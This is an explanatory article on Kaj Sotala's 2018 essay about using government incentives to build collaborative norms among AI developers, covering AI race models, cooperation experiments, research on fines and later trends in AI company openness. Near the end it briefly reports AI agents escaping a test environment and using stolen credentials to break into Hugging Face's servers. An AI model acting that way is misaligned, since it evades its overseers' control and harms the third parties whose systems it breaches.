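# Kaj Sotala's "Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI"

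## What did Sotala propose?

*Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* is a short essay on AI policy that Kaj Sotala posted on 29 June 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about the risks of advanced AI. Sotala asked whether governments could use incentives to make the machine learning researchers of the time more collaborative, in the hope that whoever later built far more capable AI would inherit the attitude. He then worked for the Foundational Research Institute, a small group that studied how to reduce the risk of very bad outcomes from advanced AI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists him there two years earlier, with a recommended grant of $20,000 to study whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do.

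Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrasted "narrow" AI, which performs well only in particular domains such as chess, with AGI, which could handle many domains, including ones new to it. They surveyed proposals for keeping AGI from doing enormous harm and counted regulation among the more promising ones for the medium term. The 2018 essay continues this interest in regulation, though the rules it discusses would affect companies that are not building AGI.

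Sotala fears an AI race, a competition to build advanced AI first in which each competitor has reason to trade safety for speed. Such a race is a collective action problem, because each party acts sensibly for itself but the result is one that none of them wants. Suppose, with invented numbers (Sotala gives none), that two companies can each either test a new system thoroughly or rush it out. If both test, each gains 3. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. If both rush, each gains 1. Rushing is the better choice whatever the other company does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both rush and gain 1 each, although they would have gained 3 each if both had tested.

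A government could break the deadlock with an external incentive, which is a reward or penalty from outside the group that changes which choice is in its members' interest. A fine of 2 for rushing is enough, because rushing then yields 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a hasty one, and testing yields more in both cases. A norm, which is a shared expectation about behavior that the group itself maintains through reputation and disapproval, could have the same effect. If the damage to their reputation deterred companies from rushing as much as the fine did, the government could repeal the fine and they would go on testing. Sotala's proposal in effect depends on the fine bringing about such a norm.

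### From incentives to inherited norms

Sotala begins with a long quotation from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted people to talk about AI as a cooperative undertaking rather than a contest. He adopts that aim and asks how to achieve it. He recognizes that hardly any machine learning researchers in 2018 were working on AGI, so their attitudes to one another might seem irrelevant. He answers this objection with a three-step argument.

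1. Find out which external incentives would push today's machine learning companies and research in a more collaborative direction.
2. Put those incentives in place through policy. The field will then come, more generally, to adopt norms and values on which collaboration is a good thing.
3. To the extent that the field which eventually builds AGI descends from today's field, it will inherit those norms. Its members will think less in terms of an arms race, and the chances of a collaborative AGI project will rise.

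Sotala's only falsifiable claims are his predictions about norms and inheritance. Somebody would still have to do the research to find suitable incentives. Sotala expects the odds of collaboration to improve but does not estimate by how much.

Sotala bases the claim that policy can change norms on an analogy with workplace accidents. A law that holds companies responsible for accidents gives them a reason to reduce them, and one way to do that is to build a culture in which everyone takes safety concerns seriously. New workers then learn the culture from existing ones, and Sotala thinks it may survive even if the outside rules that gave rise to it change.

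A government that wanted to regulate AGI directly in 2018 would have had to write rules for a technology that did not exist. If the analogy holds, Sotala's proposal avoids this difficulty, because the government needs only rules that suit existing companies, and only until the habit forms. Custom would then sustain the effect into a future that legislators can't foresee.

However, workplace accidents are an imperfect analogy for AI collaboration. An employer can reduce accidents on its own and benefits even if other employers don't follow. Collaboration requires at least two companies, and one that shares its safety research with rivals who share nothing in return may fall behind. The incentive must therefore influence several companies at about the same time before a common norm can develop. Accidents are also fairly easy to count, and a regulator can penalize each one, but it is much less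 clear what a regulator would count to penalize a lack of collaboration.

A norm that works when the stakes are low may fail when they rise. In the example of the two companies, rushing was worth only 1 more than testing, so a norm with a force of 2 was more than enough to prevent it. If the prize is AGI, and a company that rushes past a careful rival gains 10 instead of 4, the same norm still leaves it with 8, compared with 3 for testing, and no longer holds it back. A norm that formed under the commercial pressures of 2018 would have to withstand a stronger temptation than its first adherents faced.

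Sotala uses "economic incentives" to mean legal and policy incentives, not prices or a model of a market. The tools he mentions include antitrust law, international agreements and privacy law. James Miller had suggested most of them to him in discussion, and Sotala added privacy law.

### What the argument takes for granted

Sotala assumes that "most people don't want to destroy the world, AI developers included," but he thinks they can easily end up in a situation where everyone has a rational incentive to do what nobody wants. He therefore wants mechanisms that help developers act on a preference they already have. He warns against patronizing them, citing Seth Baum on the resentment that unwelcome rules can cause.

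That picture fits developers who fear a catastrophe and rush only because others do. Developers who think the danger is negligible would instead see the race as ordinary competition and a law that slows it down as an imposition, even if the government consulted them first. Sotala does not discuss how many developers belonged to each group.

Sotala also writes of the field as though it had one culture. A university group that publishes everything, a company that guards its data and a state laboratory may well have different norms. A commenter on the post raised a similar worry, that nations could still fall into a military arms race even if most researchers were collaborative. The commenter added that if several advanced AI systems came to exist, people would have to ensure cooperation between the systems as well as between their builders. Sotala answered the commenter's request for a precedent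 with the example of civil engineering, but he did not respond to the point about nations.

The field that builds AGI can inherit the norms of the 2018 field only if there is continuity between the two. Sotala acknowledges with the phrase "to the extent that" that this continuity may be partial, but he gives no reason to expect much or little of it. Continuity could fail if AGI came from somewhere else, such as a secret government programme, or if the same companies grew so fast that newcomers outnumbered the people who were supposed to teach them the norms.

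Governments must be able to tell good incentives from bad ones, which is harder when nobody has said what the incentives should produce. Sotala admits that "cooperativeness" could use a more specific definition. One candidate is openness, which means publishing research, code or models for anyone to use. He would rather distinguish openness from cooperation in general, because cooperation may make AI safer while openness may make it less safe. But he suspects that the two are hard to separate in practice and that cooperation may always bring some openness. He cites Nick Bostrom on the mixed effects that openness could have on competition.

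Sotala goes no further, and this gap matters in practice because collaboration can take different forms. Carmakers can pool their records of self-driving car accidents, two laboratories can merge their research, and rivals can promise one another not to release a system before a certain date. A law that encouraged carmakers to share accident records might do nothing for the other two, and the promise between rivals bears most directly on a race.

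### The restatement and the reception

Rohin Shah (2018) summarized Sotala's post on 9 July in *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shah was optimistic about developing AGI collaboratively but unsure that government incentives were the way to get there, because rules that originated with government would probably aim at the wrong problems. Shah preferred that researchers write guidelines themselves and adopt them voluntarily. Governments might later make these guidelines law, or companies might adopt them.

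The same paragraph appears in the comments on the post, where Sotala replied to it. He agreed that developers should help design the incentives, but pointed out that voluntary arrangements work only to the extent that everyone has an incentive to follow them, which is missing in an arms race. In the earlier example of the two companies, a pledge to test with nothing to enforce it would still leave 4 greater than 3.

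Shah was still puzzled about the route, because a voluntary code that some researchers adopt and that later becomes law seemed very different from a law that officials draft with advice from researchers. Sotala accepted neither description. He wrote that talking about introducing external incentives suggests that AI development had none, when everyone always works under some incentives, and those that nobody designed on purpose are likely to be bad. His revised proposal was to ask AI researchers which incentives they already face and what improvements they would want, and then to make those improvements with the policy tools at hand.

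Sotala gave liability as his example. If an AI system got out of control and killed people, courts would apply existing laws. He was unsure whether those laws encouraged the right behaviour in developers, but he knew that nobody had designed them for that purpose, so he thought there might be room for improvement. Shah replied that this made sense.

The restatement is easier to defend than the original post. It no longer describes government as intruding on a field that had been free of outside pressure, and it could be worth acting on even if no lasting norm formed, because a better liability law would do some good while it was in force. It does not fully answer Shah's doubt, since legislators may still enact something else even if researchers diagnose the incentives correctly. It is also not obvious that undesigned incentives are usually bad. Scientists gain reputation by publishing their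 results, which encourages at least one kind of collaboration even though no legislator planned it.

The post drew moderate interest. A 2025 listing in the site's archive shows it with 45 points and 15 comments, a few of which belong to other discussions, while the best-received posts of the same week had 100 points or more. Sotala probably also entered it for the AI Alignment Prize. One minute after it went up, and a day before the deadline, a comment linking to it appeared in the thread where Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) were collecting technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for the prize. When they announced the results in July, they reported 12 participants and divided the $10,000 between Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner, who had both written on more technical subjects.

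In December 2018 Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed each year's AI safety research for donors, briefly discussed the post. Larks took its central idea to be cultural lock-in, in which the norms people adopt for narrow AI would carry over to AGI, but said it was unfortunately unclear how to bring this about. The criticism is fair, because the first step in Sotala's plan is to find the right incentives. Apart from a short passage on privacy law, he does not explain how the laws he mentions would make AI companies more willing to work with each other.

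## How did the proposal fit with other writing on AI races at the time?

Much of the writing on AI races in 2018 drew on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each is tempted to get ahead by skimping on safety. The model helps show what the collaborative norms discussed in Sotala's post could change.

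### The race as a calculation

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which it gets by chance, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

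Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by 0.3. The leader would like to be completely safe, but then the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.7. So the leader has to cut its precautions until the follower no longer gains by undercutting it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win at a safety of about s − 0.3, which is also its payoff from undercutting. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = 0.3/e, so the leader can keep its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

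With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. This only requires the follower to mind losing less, so nobody needs to discover a new safety technique.

In the full model the lead varies, because Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. They also vary what the teams know. For two teams and a µ of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

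| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, but did not explain what would make competitors do these things. Sotala's incentives are one possible answer. A legal penalty for haste would change the payoffs directly, and the norm he hoped it would leave behind would lower enmity. The norm would have to reach the companies that are behind as well as the leader, because the followers' readiness to undercut the leader limits how cautious the leader can be.

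The table also shows that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. This is awkward for anyone who favours collaboration, because collaborators can hardly avoid learning how far along their partners are. rk and Sempere (2018), in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, attributed the model's harsh results to a sharp jump in the chance of winning. Even the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory, so a team just behind the leader can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety.

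They replaced the jump with a chance of winning that rises gradually as a team spends more on speed. A team should then move money from safety to speed only if

The proportional fall in a team's chance of a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of the value it expects to lose if the rival wins.

Suppose the move would lower a team's chance of making its AI safe from 50% to 45%, a relative fall of 10%, and raise its chance of winning from 50% to 52%, a relative rise of 4%. The left side is then 2.5. If the rival is equally careful, the right side is the enmity, which is at most 1, so the team should not cut its safety budget. If the same loss of safety raised its chance of winning to 65%, the left side would be about 0.33, and a team with an enmity of 0.5 should make the move. A race to the bottom is therefore no longer inevitable in this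 gentler version of the race, though enmity still matters and so would Sotala's norms.

Rohin Shah, who had doubted Sotala's reliance on government, argued in a comment on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* that such jumps mostly don't exist in reality. Nobody can be sure who will win, he thought, and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that it is probably harmless for companies to know a little more about each other's progress. Another commenter thought the real pressure came from a long series of rounds that each reward whoever has invested most in capabilities. A laboratory that shows nothing profitable this year can't hire a large team next year. That seems closer to how companies operate, and the pressure remains even if the chance of winning the final prize changes smoothly.

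Later theoretical work has been more favorable to transparency. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported on *Racing to Ruin*, in which researchers at MIT and Columbia asked what would let rival AI companies slow down together. Their two main answers were trust and some transparency about the technology's development.

### What to share

Having a rival's research differs from knowing how far the rival has got, because the research helps a follower catch up. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a report that Sotala cited in its later journal version, Bostrom (2016) considered a case in which all developers had the same algorithms and source code. They would then differ mainly in computing power and data. More teams would be close to the front, and the leader would have less room for caution.

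Suppose making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A team that is a year ahead can do this work and keep its lead, but one that is a month ahead would lose its lead to a less careful team if it did the same. A safety mechanism that makes the system a hundred times slower creates the same problem. And the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

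In the 2013 formula, sharing research raises the risk of disaster by shrinking the lead, while goodwill lowers it by reducing enmity. If sharing cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 and better relations halve the enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 80%.

Bostrom also thought openness could help, because developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if somebody else builds it first, have less reason to put speed before safety. He thought openness about safety techniques and an organization's goals was probably good, and he was more worried about sharing source code and scientific results. He also anticipated part of Sotala's argument about inheritance, suggesting that a cultural norm of openness might take root early and make developers more likely to share advanced AI later. But a lasting norm will preserve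 the dangerous kinds of sharing along with the useful ones, so it is important to choose the right norm at the start.

A commenter on *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* compared AI to nuclear physics, which gives people both power plants and bombs, and suggested that it might be best if people working on safety collaborated while those working on capabilities were left "fumbling alone in the dark". The commenter then noticed that Sotala had already distinguished openness from cooperation in general. This distinction answers the objection in principle, since two companies can share safety tests while keeping their system designs private, but Sotala doubted that openness and cooperation could be kept separate in practice.

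### When cooperation pays

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In the model's terms, this is a promise from a follower. A leader that believed the promise would no longer have to fear that OpenAI would undercut it, and could use its lead to work on safety. But the promise covers only rivals that OpenAI approves of, and it does nothing to restrain a third company.

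A year after Sotala's post, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) cited that commitment in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a much fuller account of when companies gain by cooperating. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation. They defined cooperation more narrowly than Sotala did. Under their definition, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety, security and social benefit at an acceptable level, even if it competes in everything else.

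They identified five conditions that make this more likely. The last column applies them to the earlier example of the two companies.

| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks the other will probably be careful | p, the probability it assigns to this |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 3 each |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if its rival rushes | 0 for the careful one |
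| Low advantage | A company gains little by rushing past a careful rival | 4 for the hasty one |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both rush | 1 each |

If p is the chance that its rival tests, a company can expect 3p from testing and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from rushing. Rushing is better by 1 whatever the value of p, so trust alone doesn't give a company reason to test. Now suppose a law reduces the gain from rushing past a careful rival from 4 to 2. Rushing then yields p + 1, and testing is better whenever p is more than one half, so each company will be careful if it sufficiently expects the other to be. This supports Sotala's reply to Shah that voluntary arrangements need incentives behind them. It also suggests that norms could complement the law instead of replacing it, by building the trust that companies need for cooperation to be worthwhile under the law.

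Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies: correcting false beliefs about AI development, doing joint research, opening more of the work to oversight, and creating incentives for high standards of safety. Sotala's proposal belongs mainly under the fourth. The incentives Askell and colleagues describe include social approval, money, early access to the newest computing hardware, and legal penalties. They say that enmity makes cooperation harder, because a company that hates to lose to a particular rival has more to fear from being the only one that is careful.

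They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that this may be false, since companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. They also noted that companies cooperate more readily when they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other's bad faith in the next round. Very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, so norms that developed among companies with years of business ahead of them might weaken just when AGI seemed close.

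### Stories about a race

The first of those strategies, correcting false beliefs, is close to Sotala's starting idea. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the story of a race from an actual race and thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also had practical reasons for preferring a cooperative story. In the passage Sotala quoted, they pointed out that testing a self-driving car in enough different conditions may cost far more than developing the basic technology, so companies would benefit from pooling their data on accidents and near-accidents.

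Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to change how people talk about AI, while Sotala wanted to change companies' economic incentives. Talking about AI differently could raise p, each company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, but a company would still get a payoff of 4 for racing against a careful rival and only 3 for being careful too. But a government that believes AI development is a race may never pass the law that Sotala needs, so the two proposals depend on each other more than his post suggests.

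Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written about the story that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence and lasting geopolitical dominance, which is a stronger claim than that the two countries compete. He concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

One of his co-authors set out evidence for this view in spring 2026, in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading applications through the economy and does not mention AGI. The country's latest five-year plan refers only to exploring paths towards general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. This evidence is suggestive, but official plans may not reveal everything a state intends,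 and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. American restrictions on chip exports may also explain part of the difference in approach.

### When governments race

A commenter had warned Sotala about arms races between nations. In the United States in 2025, belief in such a race created a further problem by making the government less willing to restrain its own companies. That year's US AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found the same language among Republicans and Democrats, along with the view that regulation must not hamper the country's ability to beat China. Companies had used this argument in 2024, when California considered a bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned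 that the bill would let China take the lead, according to Transformer.

Sotala's proposal needs a government outside the race to change the competitors' payoffs. A government that sees itself as a competitor is in the same position as the two companies, except that no higher authority can fine it for rushing. Sotala listed international agreements among his tools but did not say how states might reach one. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI and explores other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

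It is less clear that the two states were racing to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no such race had begun, despite what politicians and executives were saying. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real contest as one among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. If that is right, American law could reach most of the competitors, which would help Sotala's proposal, provided legislators can be persuaded to act.

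China could start to race because it believes America already is, so time may be limited. In the summer of 2025, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. By the following spring, the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI.

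## Can incentives create norms that last until AGI?

When a commenter asked Sotala for a precedent, he pointed to civil engineering. As he understood it, engineers have a strong safety culture partly because accidents killed many people and drew the attention of regulators and insurers. He didn't know how many of the reforms came from this pressure and how many from people not wanting to kill anyone else. But he guessed that the pressure had played a major part, because people had foreseen several of the accidents and good intentions hadn't prevented them.

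Even if Sotala guessed right, the example supports only half of what he needs to establish. Civil engineers are still subject to building codes, licensing and lawsuits, so their behaviour can't show whether the culture would survive without those pressures.

There is better evidence that outside pressure works while it lasts. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 firms in dangerous California industries that regulators had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar firms that had no inspection. After an inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign of damage to sales, jobs or credit ratings. The US Department of Labor rated the paper's causal evidence as moderate, because Levine and colleagues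 did not have the list from which the regulators had drawn the firms and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

These are substantial effects for a single visit, but they don't show that the firms developed a culture of safety. Injuries could also have fallen because managers installed guards on machines, or because firms knew the inspectors could come back.

### When the incentive goes away

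In a laboratory, researchers can remove an incentive completely and see what people do next. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people play a game much like the earlier example of the two companies. Players earned 4 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. In one group, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round together. Defecting gained a player 1 immediately but risked losing 3 in every later round, and a pair could expect seven more rounds on average. In the other group, defecting against a cooperator earned 6 and the chance of another round was only 1 in 8, so a player gained 2 and risked losing about 0.4 on average. Most people in the first group learned to cooperate, and most in the second learned to defect.

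Each person then decided what share of a sum of money to give to a stranger who could do nothing in return. People from the cooperative group gave 22.7% on average and the others gave 9.5%. Peysakhovich and Rand got a similar result online with 237 Americans, who gave to strangers who had not taken part in the first stage. In another experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative group were more willing to pay to punish someone else's selfishness.

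This is close to what Sotala predicted, except that it happened within a single session. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from people learning to be selfish rather than generous. The effect was also weaker among careful thinkers. Everyone answered three short problems that had tempting wrong answers, and among the 31 people in the first experiment who got all three right, the first-stage rules made no significant difference.

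Peysakhovich and Rand concluded that cooperation had become an intuitive habit, which people can override if they stop to think. A company deciding whether to release an AI system has a board, lawyers and probably several weeks to think, so such a habit might not affect the decision much. The role of intuition is also in doubt. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records three failed attempts to repeat an earlier experiment by Rand and others that had linked intuition to cooperation.

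In *Habits of Virtue*, the incentive to cooperate came from the other players. *From good institutions to good norms*, by Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, tested an incentive imposed from above, which is more like a law. The researchers put 516 Americans into groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, players chose how many of their 140 points to contribute to a common fund, which the researchers increased and divided equally. In some groups, each player also had a 5% to 20% chance of being inspected in each round, and an inspected player lost 1.5 points for every point held back.

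A purely selfish player would have ignored this threat. Even with a 20% chance of inspection, holding back a point gained at least 0.5 points, while the expected fine was 0.3. Yet people contributed about 83% of their points with inspections and 46% without them, and a 5% chance of inspection worked as well as a 20% chance. This is encouraging for Sotala, who thinks most developers already want to avoid disaster, because a light penalty may be enough when people are willing to cooperate as long as others do.

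Afterwards, people from the inspected groups gave a stranger 32.4% of a new sum of money, compared with 25.3% for the rest. The difference was larger when they made this choice straight after the group game, and was not significant when they played another short game in between.

The inspections also didn't directly make people more willing to punish selfishness in others. A norm needs people who object when somebody breaks it, and here the inspector had done that for them. Players in *Habits of Virtue* had to deal with defectors themselves, which may explain why they were more willing to punish afterwards. If so, a law that leaves companies some part in holding each other to account would be more likely to create a norm that survives the law's repeal than one that leaves all enforcement to a regulator.

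A law may also affect behaviour that it doesn't cover. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical games side by side and enforced cooperation in only one of them. Cooperation also rose in the other. In an earlier version of the paper, they put this spillover at up to 30 to 40% of the direct effect. A duty to share accident data might therefore make companies more cooperative about safety research too, at least while the duty is in force.

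AI companies would have years to notice that a law was no longer in force, whereas the people who gave money to strangers had no chance to learn from experience that selfishness would now earn them more. Players in Duffy and Ochs's experiment did have that chance. They had learned to cooperate with a regular partner, and when the researchers began pairing them with strangers, they kept cooperating for a short time and then mostly stopped. Cooperation also persisted only briefly when Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs instead of the partners. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, report slightly more hopeful results. Contributions to a common fund did not fall straight back to their old level when the incentives ended, and rewards had a more lasting effect than penalties. But fines produced the highest contributions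 while they were in force, so a government might have to choose between more cooperation while an incentive is in force and more after it ends.

### When an incentive does harm

An incentive can also leave a group worse off than before. In 1998 Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

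| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Many readers have concluded that the fine turned a duty to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty for lateness was 10 shekels. Before then, they had reason to fear something serious, because the contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late. They still knew how small the penalty was after the fine was removed. In the same way, a small statutory fine for withholding safety data could show AI companies how cheap it is to refuse.

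Gneezy and Rustichini thought that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. They also watched the centres for only four weeks after the fine ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the same situation in an online survey and got the opposite result, with fines reducing how late people expected to be. But people may not predict their own lateness accurately, so the survey is only weak evidence against the finding from real parents.

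Research on other incentives is mixed. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight experiments on work contracts in which incentives could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the researchers abolished them. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources in real life. Payments increased conservation, and having been paid did not, on average, make people conserve less once the payments stopped.

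Sotala's proposal needs more than that, because the improvement has to last. *What Happens When Payments End?* (Winkler-Schor and Brauer, 2024) reviews programmes that paid people to exercise, study or protect land. Many never checked behaviour after the payments ended, and most of those that did found that people had returned to their old behaviour. Payments are different from legal duties, but this is probably the closest large body of evidence on what happens outside the laboratory when an incentive ends.

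Besides paying people, the few programmes with lasting effects either built up habits or changed what people believed about their peers. Winkler-Schor and Brauer describe how changing these beliefs could create a norm. An incentive gets most people to do something, and onlookers, who tend to underestimate the incentive, conclude that their peers do it because they think it is right. The onlookers then come to see the behaviour as proper too. This may work less well among AI companies, because executives who pay lawyers to comply with a law know that their competitors also comply because the law requires it.

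### Rules that developers accept

Sotala's warning that developers may resent rules they find pointless comes from Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), which distinguishes two ways of getting developers to build beneficial AI. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, give developers a reason to build it even if they don't want to. Intrinsic measures make them want to, for example by cultivating norms or by having people they respect argue for it.

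Baum argued that the success of an extrinsic measure can depend on how people feel about it. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally work even though hardly anyone enforces them, but a ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest.

Resentment would do more damage to Sotala's proposal than to an ordinary regulation. A law against dangerous machinery can prevent injuries even if every factory owner hates it. But Sotala's law is an extrinsic measure meant to produce an intrinsic motive, and developers are unlikely to adopt a value they associate with a pointless rule.

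He therefore wanted developers to help design the incentives, and evidence from a French town offers some support for this. In 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. They attributed the contrast with Haifa partly to a working group in which parents helped shape the policy, and partly to the town's explanation of it, which stressed the trouble lateness caused staff.

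The French fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents could not assume that a small payment was the worst penalty they faced. Deschamps and Pénin could not separate the effect of consultation from that of a tougher penalty. The fine was also still in force when they measured its effect, so they could not show that the new punctuality would outlast it.

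### What the AI companies inherited

No government enacted Sotala's incentives as a programme, so we can't tell from events since 2018 whether they would have created a lasting norm. We can still see what happened over that period to the norms the field already had.

One of these was openness. In *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, published the year before Sotala's post, Conn (2017) asked researchers about a proposed principle that AI developers should foster cooperation, trust and transparency. Joshua Greene, a Harvard professor, wanted people to commit to such norms before anyone had a strong incentive to do otherwise, which is close to Sotala's own reasoning. Shahar Avin, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, thought that open publication by companies was "growing into a norm" that put pressure on the more secretive ones. He expected that researchers could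 hold their employers to such norms because their skills were in high demand. But Susan Craw, a computing professor, suspected that the principle would suit universities better than companies, and Patrick Lin, another professor, doubted that there was a single AI community to share a culture.

Scientists have a long-standing norm of sharing results, and the philosopher Remco Heesen has modelled why it can survive among people who care only about credit. A scientist who publishes an intermediate result gets credit for it at once, but also helps rivals with the next step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has two steps worth 100 in total, and a team has finished the first. If it publishes, it gets credit for that step and has a 50% chance of finishing the second step first. If it keeps the result secret, it has a 70% chance of finishing first and getting all 100, but gets nothing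 if it loses. If each step is worth 50, publishing is worth 50 + 25 = 75 and secrecy is worth 70, so the team publishes. If the first step is worth only 10 and the second 90, publishing is worth 10 + 45 = 55 and secrecy is still worth 70, so the team keeps the result secret.

The second case is more like commercial AI, where most of the profit comes at the end, when a company has something to sell. Companies have more reason to share safety research. A model by another philosopher, Michael Strevens, implies that rivals gain by pooling results as long as this doesn't change anyone's chance of coming first. Sharing a new safety test is less likely to change those chances than sharing a new training method. If companies simply followed their interests, they would therefore become more secretive about how they build their systems but remain fairly willing to cooperate on safety.

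AI companies seem to have become less open in recent years. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and was holding back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate how much companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some criteria and added companies in between, so the scores may exaggerate the decline.

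Cooperation on safety has meanwhile taken new forms. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Each had relaxed some safeguards for the testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

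These examples show real collaboration, but they are weak evidence that earlier norms were passed down, because a company can benefit from a rival's tests or an outside investigation regardless of what its staff believed in 2018. A better test of a norm is whether it survives when it conflicts with the company's interests. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 may have been such a case.

On 1 October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published an open letter, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes as addressed to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling sensitive information. Korbak wrote that the reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According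 to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The reply, as Chan reported it, gave no further details.

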